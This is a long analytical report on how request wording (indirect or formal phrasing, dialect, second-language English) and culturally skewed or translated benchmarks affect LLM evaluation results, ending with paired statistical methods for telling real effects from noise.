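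ToolTalk's scoring produces larger losses than a test with single-step tasks would. A model succeeds in a conversation only if it makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action, and each conversation has about four user turns. If a model handles each turn correctly 85% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the conversations. If its success rate per turn falls to 74%, it completes 30%. An 11-point drop per turn is therefore enough to produce the observed 22-point loss. The loss is still real for a user who needs all four steps, because the job is left unfinished.

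The 10.7-point loss on WorkBench's indirect rewrites needs more caution. Only 64 of the 90 rewrites passed the checks, mainly because a hint often failed to identify which record the user wanted to change. Chen and colleagues still report a result for all 90 tasks. If that result includes the 26 rejected rewrites, some of the loss comes from requests that had become harder to understand. This is less of a problem for the ToolTalk result, which covers 49 of the 50 conversations.

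### Why polite requests go unanswered

The agents mostly failed by leaving work undone. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that gpt-5.6-terra made fell by about 11 points for indirect requests and 10 for formal ones, while its rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which it used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for almost all of the loss in accuracy.

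Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents' performance depends on how explicitly a request states the action. In "Move the meeting to Friday", the main verb names the action. In "I would be grateful if you could move the meeting to Friday", the action is in a subordinate clause, and "Friday would suit me better" doesn't mention it. The researchers analysed the grammar of the rewrites and found that indirect versions were the least likely to keep the original main verb as the main verb, and that formal versions were also among the least likely. This pattern is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the rewrites differed in many other ways.

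Doing less can be the right response to an unclear instruction. With formal requests, gpt-5.6-terra also made fewer unwanted changes on WorkBench, in 4.8% of tasks instead of 8.9%. An assistant that isn't sure whether "Friday would suit me better" is an instruction should probably ask before it moves a meeting. Doing nothing is harder to defend after "Could you please move the meeting to Friday", which is clearly a request.

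Rambling requests lowered gpt-5.6-terra's accuracy on EnronQA by 26 points when it used a search program that matches keywords, because the extra words led the program to the wrong emails. Among questions for which the program had originally found the right email, it still found that email for 96% of the least padded requests but only 45% of the most padded. Accuracy fell by 3 points with a search program that had learned which words matter. A company could fix most of this problem by changing the search program without replacing the model.

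Users may not notice these failures. Chen and colleagues examined 237 cases in which the search had missed the right email, and the model still answered confidently in 176 of them. Grading errors explained some of the apparent failures. Of 44 answers that a style rewrite seemed to have spoiled even though the search had found the right email, nine were due to a faulty answer key or an overly strict grader.

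The study also compared gpt-5.6-terra with two other models, gpt-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6, on EnronQA and ToolTalk. Gpt-5.6-terra scored highest with the original wording but had the largest number of significant losses when requests were reworded, while Kimi had the fewest. On ToolTalk, gpt-5.6-terra led Kimi by 13 points with the original requests and by roughly 3 with formal ones. A buyer who relied on the standard score would still have picked the better model for formal writers, but would have greatly overestimated its lead.

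Chen and colleagues measured how systems respond to wording, not how different groups write, so none of this shows which people lose out. The losses would disadvantage a particular group only if its members hinted, or wrote formally, more than others did. That is plausible for people whose upbringing or workplace taught them that blunt instructions are rude, but somebody would have to measure it.

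### English as a second language

Early work on this question described the user to the model. In 2024, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short user biographies in front of benchmark questions and found that leading models of the time did worse when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The models could react to the biography however the question was worded. Later studies have changed the English used in the questions.

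*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) started from real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, such as asking for help with an email or a story. A model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of skill. One translation at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", and a more fluent version says that the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". The researchers then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 models with downloadable weights.

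They rated each request from 1 to 4 on several aspects of writing, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. Each extra point for a request's content, vocabulary, grammar or mechanics (mostly spelling and punctuation) went with an answer score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, or 0.12 to 0.42 points higher from the bottom of a scale to the top. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher, so at the upper end, weak English on one scale went with about as large a drop in score as switching to a model a hundred times smaller.

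Content and mechanics had the largest effects. Content isn't purely a matter of convention, because the translating model's instructions for the lowest level called for ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", and anyone who makes a vaguer request should expect a less useful answer. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so most weren't badly distorted, but small losses of detail could still make the answers worse.

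Zhou and colleagues also compared requests with similar meanings. Requests with better content, vocabulary and mechanics still got better answers, organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse answers. This comparison used only three models, and it gives little support to the idea that grammatical mistakes are what hold second-language speakers back.

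Models also tended to give poorly organised answers to poorly organised requests, and to use a limited vocabulary when the request did, though they rarely copied spelling mistakes. This is a problem for people who want help because their written English is weak. These results, too, come from three of the 34 models.

The weakest part of the study is the automated judge. On a sample of 100 answers, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average of two people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The two people agreed with each other reasonably well, at 0.71 on a different scale. Both the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and the model that wrote the translations were among the 34 models tested.

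Random errors by the judge would make the estimates less precise without creating a false effect. But if the judge consistently rates polished prose higher than people do, and models give polished answers to polished requests, the judge will exaggerate how much better those answers are. Zhou and colleagues showed the judge a clean translation of each request so that it wouldn't mark an answer down just because the question was badly written. Even so, the results are better evidence that fluency matters than of how much it matters. The writing also came from a model imitating learners, not from learners.

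### Are newer models less sensitive to layout?

In 2023, changes to a prompt's layout that a human reader would hardly notice could greatly change a model's results. Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested prompts that included a few worked examples, varying features such as spacing and the separators between parts of the prompt. In the most extreme case, results for Llama 2 13B differed by 76 percentage points. Research in 2024 also found that formatting and the order of the examples affected results.

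Recent evidence suggests that some models, but not all, have become much less sensitive to how a question is presented. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reversed the order of the answers to a survey question about how much attention people pay to politics. This lowered the share of human respondents choosing one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by less than one point for models from OpenAI and Qwen, but by 10.6 points for Mistral's. This is only one question, and because it has no correct answer, the result measures a tendency to choose options by position rather than accuracy.

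*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each question. The median model scored 93.8% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. But of the problems it solved in the original wording, it got 18% wrong in at least one other wording. That share ranged from 8% to 82% across models.

The 18% depends on how many wordings the researchers try. If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each wording, independently of the others, it will fail at least once in ten wordings 18% of the time. Changes also went in both directions. Of the problems it originally failed, the median model solved 64% in at least one other wording. The original wording did not systematically favour or handicap the models. Ordinary rewording therefore changes many individual answers but leaves the average much the same, as happened when Gemma answered MMLU questions in AAE.

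In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in groups of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related questions.

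Much of that fall would occur even if the model's mistakes were independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), only slightly above the observed 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the related questions can also differ in their objects or layout, not just their wording. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. The exam shows that the best models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but it gives little reason to think that wording causes them.

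Newer models can still be sensitive to wording when they have to act. gpt-5.6-terra, which lost 22 points on indirect requests, was released long after Gemma 2B. But its large losses are on tasks that Gemma never attempted, so we can't use the two studies to tell whether sensitivity has gone up or down.

### Does generated dialect resemble real speech?

Most of the dialect results above depend on text that a program generated by rule. In Chen and colleagues' study, the program applied every feature it could, as a deliberate worst case, so the text doesn't resemble how people talk. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) uses 100 excerpts from interviews in which AAE speakers talked to African American interviewers they knew well. A linguist looked for five well-known grammatical features in 500 turns of conversation.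 The most common, leaving out a form of "to be", occurred in 32 turns. She would have found none of the five in 37 of the 100 excerpts.

Programs also get some dialect features wrong and leave others out. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native speakers, including professional linguists, rated how common various grammatical features are in their own dialects. Their ratings agreed with the database behind Multi-VALUE only 34% of the time. An earlier method that relied on the same database gave an Irish speaker the word "thou", which Irish annotators considered archaic. It also missed "hot press", the Irish name for a linen closet. The database covers only grammar, so a program that follows it won't change vocabulary or spelling.

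For AAE, the best comparison suggests that such exaggerated text understates how much scores fall for real speakers. De Timmerman and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues added AAE grammar to reasoning problems by rule, scores fell considerably less than when AAE speakers rewrote the same problems. The speakers had changed more than the grammar, as in the programming item described earlier. If those other changes lower scores more than missing verb endings do, a program that changes only the grammar will underestimate the loss, however often it applies the rules.

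Human rewrites are better than generated ones, but they still aren't a sample of what users type. Someone hired to rewrite a mathematics problem in African American English may use more dialect than she would in her own messages to a chatbot. Her version may also be longer or less precise than the original, which would make it harder for reasons unrelated to dialect.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started instead with more than 17,000 real tweets in AAE, which a model translated into standard English. Six models with downloadable weights then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of those differences may come from the translation. When the researchers kept only pairs whose translations had passed extra checks, Gemma 3 still gave different labels to about 13%, compared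 with 15% before. These figures can't be compared with the losses of accuracy on BoolQ or EnronQA, because a difference in labels doesn't show which label was wrong.

There is little evidence on how dialect affects the performance of the leading models of late 2026. Oh and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested identified a user's variety of English only about 70% of the time, and Canadian English less than 40% of the time. This can matter when a British customer asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning underwear, but a model doesn't need to know where a user comes from to solve an arithmetic problem.

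None of these studies measured how accurately GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, completes a task when the user writes in dialect. The closest evidence is that gpt-5.6-terra scored three to four points lower on questions about emails when the test used program-generated dialect. An AAE speaker's own messages could lower a current model's score by more than that or have no effect.

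## Whose knowledge do benchmarks count as general knowledge?

Rewording a question doesn't change the knowledge needed to answer it. MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark from the dialect experiments, includes an accounting exam question about when "the Sales Article of the UCC" makes a seller responsible for goods being fit for the buyer's particular purpose. The answer is that the seller must know that purpose and know that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. The UCC is the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in nearly every American state, but the question doesn't mention the United States. An accountant in Nairobi who knows Kenyan sales law thoroughly might get it wrong, and so might a model that would give her excellent advice on Kenyan sales law.

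The answer key is correct here, because the American rule is the same wherever the person asking lives. The cultural assumption is in the choice of American law for a test of professional knowledge. In questions about manners, the key itself can be wrong. Suppose a benchmark asks whether you should leave a tip after a good restaurant meal. In New York you should, but in Tokyo customers normally don't. If the key accepts only "yes", a model that gives a diner in Tokyo the right advice loses a mark.

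The answer key for MMLU's Moral Scenarios exam is specific to one country. The model has to judge whether characters in short stories did something wrong, and Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global MMLU* that the instructions specify "moral standards in the US". Naming the country makes the key defensible as a record of American opinion. But the marks go into the same total as the marks for algebra, so anyone who sees only the total can't tell that some of them were for agreeing with American moral opinion.

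### How much of MMLU depends on culture?

Singh and colleagues recruited 200 annotators, both paid professionals and volunteers, to review 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators read each question, marking it if a correct answer depended on knowing about a culture, a region or a dialect of English. The researchers classed a question as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers gave it the same mark.

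| Subject area | Questions read | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| All | 2,850 | 792 | 28% |

Of the sensitive questions about a single region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of the sensitive questions about a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, and South Asian culture was next at 4%.

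A question can be sensitive without being faulty. MMLU includes a high school exam in American history, which naturally requires knowledge of America. The 28% is therefore an estimate of how much of the test depends on such knowledge, not of how many questions are faulty. The estimate also gives every subject equal weight, although some subjects have many more questions than others in the full test.

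The researchers then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, first on all 2,850 questions and then separately on the sensitive and the neutral ones. Compared with the full ranking, using only the neutral questions moved an average of 3.4 models per language, by a total of 3.7 places. Using only the sensitive questions moved an average of 5.7 models, by a total of 7.3 places. When two neighbouring models swap positions, that counts as two places, so even 7.3 places is equivalent to fewer than four such swaps.

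Some of the difference would appear even if culture had no effect. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. The two sets also cover different subjects, with more than half of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities and 45% of the neutral ones from science, technology and mathematics. A model that is good at mathematics and weak at history will do worse on the sensitive questions, whichever country the history is about. Singh and colleagues also made a smaller test with 200 questions of each kind per language, and report that results still varied more on the sensitive ones. Using equal numbers corrects for the difference in set size, but not necessarily for the difference in subjects.

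Even a large change in the rankings would be little evidence of how well models serve users outside the West. Most of the sensitive questions are about the United States and Europe, so a model that rises on them is better than its rivals at answering questions about those places. The results can't show which model is best at answering questions about Kenya, for example.

### Who writes the questions?

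Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, looked for a link between what benchmarks contain and who makes them. Their study, which Branford and Kraft cite, covers 20 datasets and the papers that introduced 30 popular benchmarks. For each dataset, the researchers matched the people, places and events in the questions to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked up details such as gender, religion and location.

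Human annotators worked on 29 of the benchmarks, but 17 papers gave no demographic information about them, and none reported their age, gender or ethnicity. The few papers that mentioned where annotators came from named only the United States, Canada or North America. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle co-wrote 13 of the papers, and researchers at the University of Washington, in the same city, co-wrote eight. All but one of the benchmarks were entirely in English, though only 12 papers mentioned this.

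The questions were skewed in the same way. The United States accounted for 56% of the locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, and 31% in the StrategyQA dataset. The United Kingdom came second in both, with 9% and 15%. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers".

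Kraft and colleagues couldn't test whether the American slant comes from American researchers writing questions about America, because the papers left out too much about who had done the work. BoolQ doesn't fit that explanation well, because its slant may reflect who was searching, or how the researchers selected the searches, more than what the researchers knew. The matching method could also exaggerate the slant. If Wikidata has better entries for small American towns than for Kenyan ones, a count based on it will miss more of the Kenyan places.

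Whether 56% is too high a share depends on which users the score is meant to describe, and most benchmark papers don't specify any. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but a much larger share of those who search in English. Kraft and colleagues call a benchmark biased if its skew follows existing inequalities of power, so by their definition BoolQ would be biased even if it represented its searchers perfectly. A company building a search assistant for Americans, however, could reasonably want the skew.

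### What translation leaves in place

Most benchmarks in other languages are translations from English. OpenAI, for example, has released a version of MMLU professionally translated into 14 languages. However good the translation, the accounting question in Swahili is still about the UCC. A Japanese version of the tipping question would still have the New York answer in its key, though most of its readers would know that answer is wrong for them. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) describe translated tests as multilingual on the surface but not in their content.

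This makes high scores easy to misread. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the smaller version of Singh and colleagues' translated test, and its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* page describes the test as covering a diverse range of languages and "cultural contexts". Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 93.2% on it. According to the firm's *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, the best score in English is about 95% and the best average across all the languages is about 93%, so the leading models of early 2026 evidently lose very little when a question is translated. But the questions all come from MMLU, so a reader in Jakarta can infer from the 93% that the model can discuss largely Western exam material, possibly in excellent Indonesian, but much less about how it handles Indonesian law or customs.

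Translation can also spoil questions that have no cultural content. For *Global PIQA*, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, researchers translated a set of simple questions about objects, space and time into 131 language varieties. They had to drop one about sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve". They dropped two others from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no words for north, south, east and west. Translation seems to affect technical subjects less. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found that the difficulty ranking of MMLU questions changed less between languages in science than in other subjects.

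### What happens when local people write the questions?

Hupkes and Bogoychev built MultiLoKo from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the researchers discarded topics that were well known worldwide. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language about the remaining topics, and other people checked the answers. Translators translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions in those languages into English, so that the researchers could compare a local test with a translated one.

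Scores in particular languages differed widely between the local and translated tests. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones in one language, and 14 points higher in another. But when Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged the scores across languages, all 11 models ranked in the same order on both tests, even the top three, which were less than half a point apart. This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues, who ranked models within each language, where these differences can't cancel out. A company that serves 30 countries could probably use a translated test to choose between models, but one that serves only Bangladesh could badly misjudge how well its choice will work there.

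Even the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 34.4%, with a gap of almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. These models date from 2024, and the marking was strict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because the marking program couldn't extract its answers, so that score doesn't measure its knowledge.

Newer models do far better on easier questions. *Global PIQA* (2025) now has 100 locally written questions in each of 136 language varieties, besides the translated set. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries contributed, and they wrote about things an average native speaker would know. About 60% of the questions involve local foods, customs or other cultural details. Each question has two possible answers. The 2026 version tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and some of these systems average over 90%. At least one model reaches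 90% in 124 of the 136 varieties.

The exceptions need a correction for guessing, because the local questions have two options and the translated ones have four. The earlier calculation that combined knowledge with random guesses, run in reverse, gives

share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is 0.5 for the local questions and 0.25 for the translated ones. The table applies this to the best score that any model achieved in five languages.

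| Language | Translated questions: score | Share known | Local questions: score | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |

*Global PIQA* attributes the drops in Lingala and Malagasy to models handling the languages better than the cultures. The raw drops of 20 and 19 points more than double after the correction. A translated test alone would have suggested that models work fairly well for Lingala speakers.

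When different people write the questions for each language, a low score can mean either that the model knows less or that the questions are harder. In Isoko, the best model struggled with simple translated questions but answered nearly all the local ones correctly. It is unlikely to understand Isoko customs better than Isoko sentences, so the local questions were probably easier. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspected the same of the questions in Tagalog, the language with the second-highest scores on their benchmark. With only 100 questions per language, chance also affects the scores. The standard error of Lingala's 72% is about 4.5 points, so its gap is probably real, but many smaller gaps may not be.

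### Whose local culture?

Local authors also bring their own assumptions. Most of *Global PIQA*'s question writers are language-technology researchers, and its organisers acknowledge that the questions may not represent whole cultures and may contain stereotypes. A researcher in Kinshasa may not cook, dress or celebrate like a farmer who speaks the same language. One group of contributors read their questions aloud to parents and grandparents, which is a sensible way to catch assumptions tied to age but is less useful for those tied to class.

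English also remained the standard of comparison to some extent. A question could count as culturally specific if it used words that don't translate well into English, and the organisers favoured such questions when they chose the final 100. The test is therefore more likely to include a dish with no English name than an ordinary local way of cooking rice.

Some benchmarks treat a whole nation as one culture. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (Johnson, Reddick and Smith, 2025) discusses KorNAT, which tests how well models match Korean knowledge and social values. For the questions about values, its creators surveyed Koreans instead of choosing one correct answer. A model's score on each of these questions is the share of respondents who picked the same option. If 45% of respondents agree with a statement and the model also selects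 "agree", it scores 0.45.

A model could score at most 0.450 on average, by choosing the most popular of the five options every time. This means that, on average, 55% of Koreans had picked a different option. Merging the options into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" raised the maximum to 0.626, but that still leaves more than a third of people outside the largest group, and an ordinary answer key would have marked them all wrong.

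Scoring each answer by the share of survey respondents who gave it records this disagreement but still rewards the majority's view. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of a country's population, and 20% of the minority agree with a statement, compared with 80% of the majority. A model that agrees would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the survey represented the whole country, but 0.20 if only the minority had answered it.

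Johnson and colleagues therefore think a national benchmark is the wrong goal for the United States. They propose one for Black Americans, with at least 6,000 respondents, but haven't built it yet. It would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a Nigerian immigrant in Houston and a retired car worker in Detroit may disagree about a lot. The researchers plan to recruit people of different ages, regions, faiths and origins, which would at least let them measure the disagreement. They also plan to have ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot designed around Black culture and history, help write the knowledge questions. That could give the chatbot an unfair advantage if anyone later tests it on those questions.

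A different Johnson, the philosopher of science Rebecca Johnson (2026), compares a model's full range of answers with the range people gave in the World Values Survey in *Measuring the Machine*. Under this method, a model that always gives the majority's answer matches a divided population poorly. This is a better way to score questions that have no agreed answer, but she compares countries, so her method still relies on national populations.

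### When is local knowledge a fair target?

It is reasonable for a New York law exam to test New York law. MMLU's US history exam is also clearly labelled, and it is useful to people who want help with American history. The problem arises when a leaderboard combines that exam with 56 others and presents the total as general knowledge, or when a publisher calls the translation a test of cultural contexts. Branford and Kraft object to this kind of label because it presents Western facts as facts about the world. They do not object to the questions themselves.

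Labelling benchmarks accurately would take almost no effort. The science benchmark GPQA, for example, already comes with a statement that it doesn't represent the questions scientists meet in practice. A more accurate label would help the accountant in Nairobi see that the score doesn't measure her work, but it wouldn't tell her which model knows Kenyan sales law. To find that out, she needs somebody to write questions about it.

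Defenders of the present benchmarks can reply that people everywhere want to know about the dominant culture. A Kenyan exporter with American customers may need to know the Uniform Commercial Code more than an American schoolteacher does, and a student in Jakarta may be applying to colleges in California. Replacing all the American questions with local ones would serve these users badly. Bourdieu and Passeron argued similarly that schools should teach every pupil what the examinations demanded.

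This is a good reason to keep American law in a benchmark, but it doesn't justify any particular share of the questions. The exporter also pays Kenyan taxes. The weight each kind of question deserves depends on what people in a place ask, and none of these studies measured that. Records of existing use would help, although they leave out users who have given up.

The reply also doesn't justify a faulty answer key. A visitor to New York needs to know that Americans tip, but the same advice is wrong for a diner in Tokyo. Adding "in New York" to a question about tipping would give it one correct answer for everyone, as "in the US" does for MMLU's moral scenarios. Real users often leave the place out, and then a good model has to work out where they are or ask. A benchmark could test for that, but its key would have to accept a clarifying question as a correct answer.

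## How can a report tell a convention effect from noise or real difficulty?

Suppose a model answers 88% of a benchmark's items correctly in standard English, but only 85% when the same items are rewritten in African American English (AAE). The dialect may have caused the three-point drop. But the drop could also be due to chance, or any change of wording might have had the same effect. Some items may have become harder when rewritten, or the program that marks the answers may be at fault. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes test development as largely ruling out such alternatives. For example, if developers say that one person knows less science than another, they have to show that neither chance nor something irrelevant to science produced the difference in scores.

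An evaluator can rule out most other explanations by following these steps in order. She names the intended users, chooses conventions they use, and writes matched variants of the items. Speakers then check that the meaning and correct answer haven't changed. She adds plain rewrites for comparison, runs every item several times, and analyses the results in pairs.

### From the users to the variants

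Suppose a city housing office wants a model to answer tenants' questions about rent, repairs and deposits. Its evaluator has 1,000 questions with agreed answers, all in standard English. If she describes the intended users only as "English speakers", she can't tell which conventions matter. A description such as "tenants in this city, many of whom speak African American English or learned English as adults" would help her identify them.

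She can find the tenants' conventions by reading old messages to the office and asking tenants how they would put a question. She needs the interviews because old messages leave out people who gave up and hide the dialect of people who switched to standard English. She should choose only a few conventions, since each one adds to the cost and the risk of a false alarm.

A *matched variant* is a rewritten item that keeps the task and the correct answer but changes one convention. The AAE version of the pepper item is a matched variant because the cook still has four peppers. If the writer had also turned the question into a hint, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the dialect or the hint caused a wrong answer. A whole dialect can count as one convention, because its features occur together in real speech.

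Lin and colleagues hired 13 AAE speakers to write their variants, including people with a background in computer science for the programming items. The variants had to sound natural and keep every number, logical condition and technical detail. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) describes a method that takes less human work. The researchers assembled 14,440 AAE prompts about health, salaries and legal matters from 546 phrases that a model had translated, so one native speaker could check every phrase.

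The translating model had to translate literally, without adding, removing or rephrasing anything. This preserves the task but excludes much of what speakers change when they rewrite freely. In one of Lin and colleagues' items, for example, a speaker changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up". Words and phrases distinctive of the human rewrites predicted GPT-4o's losses slightly better than well-known grammatical features did (correlations of −0.32 and −0.26).

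A literal rewrite of a task into a dialect can put the dialect's grammar into sentences that no speaker would construct that way. A freer rewrite sounds more like a real user but is more likely to change the task. Speakers of the dialect therefore need to check both that the wording is natural and that the task is the same.

### Did the rewrite change the task?

Checkers have to judge whether somebody would really write the new version, and whether it still has the same answer. Lin and colleagues had other speakers of African American English (AAE) edit the rewrites to sound natural, and had people who didn't speak AAE check that the essential information was still there. The team also used GPT-4o to look for further errors, and a person reviewed everything it flagged. People who don't speak a dialect may misread it, yet most users of the benchmark have to rely mainly on these checkers' judgement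 that the answers still hold.

Some published checks of translated test questions cover only naturalness. For *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), speakers of African American English compared two translation programs on fluency, coherence, understandability and overall quality. They also rated the realism of each program's sentences, giving the new one 7.97 out of 10 and the older one 7.62. A translated question could score well on all these measures and still have a different correct answer from the original.

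Agreement between checkers is also easy to misread as approval. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports 91.3% agreement on meaning among three native speakers who examined 2,000 examples. This is how often all three gave the same judgement, which could include agreeing that a rewrite was wrong. A report should also give the share of rewrites that the checkers accepted.

The same researchers used back-translation as an automatic check. A model translated each AAE tweet into standard English and then back into AAE. The researchers compared the labels for the AAE and standard versions only if the original and back-translated tweets had received the same label and native speakers had found the back-translation natural. This should remove many faulty translations, but it also removes tweets whose labels change easily, and dialect may matter most for those. The remaining tweets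 could therefore understate the effect of dialect.

A more direct check is to have people solve the items. The evaluator gives AAE speakers a mixture of standard and AAE versions, never both versions of one item, without the answer key. If they do equally well on both, the rewriting hasn't made the task harder for people who know the dialect, so a model's lower score on the AAE versions reflects a weakness in the model. If the speakers also do worse, the rewrites are probably unclear. Lin and colleagues found that models made errors on comparisons such as "half as much as he be runnin'". Testing people on the same items would show whether the dialect or the comparison caused the errors.

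### Would any rewording have done the same?

For the pepper item, a reference paraphrase, or plain rewrite in standard English, could be "A cook is making chili with two green peppers and two red peppers. What is the total number of peppers?" The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the dialect version does, because a heavier rewrite has more chances to alter the answer. Using two or three paraphrases by different writers is also safer, since a single paraphrase can itself lower scores, as the shortened requests did in Chen and colleagues' study of email assistants.

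Lin and colleagues used typing errors as a control. They measured the *perplexity* of each prompt, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average was 9.4 for standard English and 17.5 for AAE. They then added, removed and replaced words and letters in the standard prompts until their perplexity matched that of the AAE prompts. The two larger of the three models tested still did worse on the AAE prompts than on the altered standard ones, so perplexity alone can't fully explain their lower scores on AAE.

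Guessing also changes some answers when the wording stays the same. If the model is equally likely to be right or wrong on 100 of the 1,000 housing questions, it will get about 50 of them right in one of two runs and wrong in the other. Running each version of each item five times reduces the influence of an occasional lucky or unlucky answer.

Repeating each question reduces noise more on some tasks than on others. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, compares two tasks on which models averaged about 83%: answering questions about small tables of penguins and judging whether arguments are valid. The models were less consistent when they repeated the same argument question, but their scores varied more from one penguin question to the next. Extra runs would therefore steady the argument results more, while a more precise penguin score would mainly require more questions.

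How many questions she needs also depends on what she wants to claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all the questions that could have been in it. The housing office cares about the second kind, because its tenants will ask questions other than the 1,000 in the test. That claim needs a wider margin of error, because a different 1,000 questions would have given a somewhat different score.

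### Comparing the same items in pairs

Suppose the evaluator counts an item as right if the model answers it correctly in at least three of five runs. The results for the 1,000 items are:

| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in standard English** | 820 | 60 |
| **Wrong in standard English** | 30 | 90 |

The model's accuracy is 88.0% in standard English (820 + 60) and 85.0% in AAE (820 + 30). On 910 items the result was the same in both versions, so all the evidence of a difference comes from the other 90. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, calls such items "broken" if the change made a right answer wrong and "fixed" if it did the reverse. If dialect had no effect on accuracy, we should expect about 45 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b for the broken items and c for the fixed ones, as in *Compound Prompt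 Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 10 or more about 0.16% of the time. When few items change, an exact version of the test, which treats each changed item as a coin toss, is more reliable.

The evaluator also needs to know how large the loss might be. Its standard error is

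√(60 + 30 − 30² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0094

or 0.94 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the three-point loss, from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. If she had ignored the pairing and treated the two versions as separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would have run from about 0 to 6 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this advantage for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired method typically needed less than half as many items to detect the same difference (the median ratio was 2.15).

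Suppose the reference paraphrase lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, to 87.5%. Ordinary rewording then doesn't explain the remaining 2.5 points of the AAE loss. Since the 0.5 is uncertain, the evaluator should compare AAE directly with the paraphrase. If the model answers 55 items correctly only in the paraphrase and 30 only in AAE, McNemar's statistic is 625/85, or about 7.4, and the interval for the loss is 0.7 to 4.3 points. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the dialect effect could be less than one point.

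The paraphrase may change nearly as many answers as AAE does. For example, it could break 40 items and fix 35, for a total of 75 changes, compared with 90 for AAE. These totals are similar, but AAE breaks twice as many items as it fixes, while the paraphrase breaks only slightly more than it fixes.

Small benchmarks can easily miss a loss of this size. Kotawala gives a formula for the number of items needed for an 80% chance of a significant result. In this case it comes to

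items needed = 7.85 × (share of items that change − loss²) / loss²

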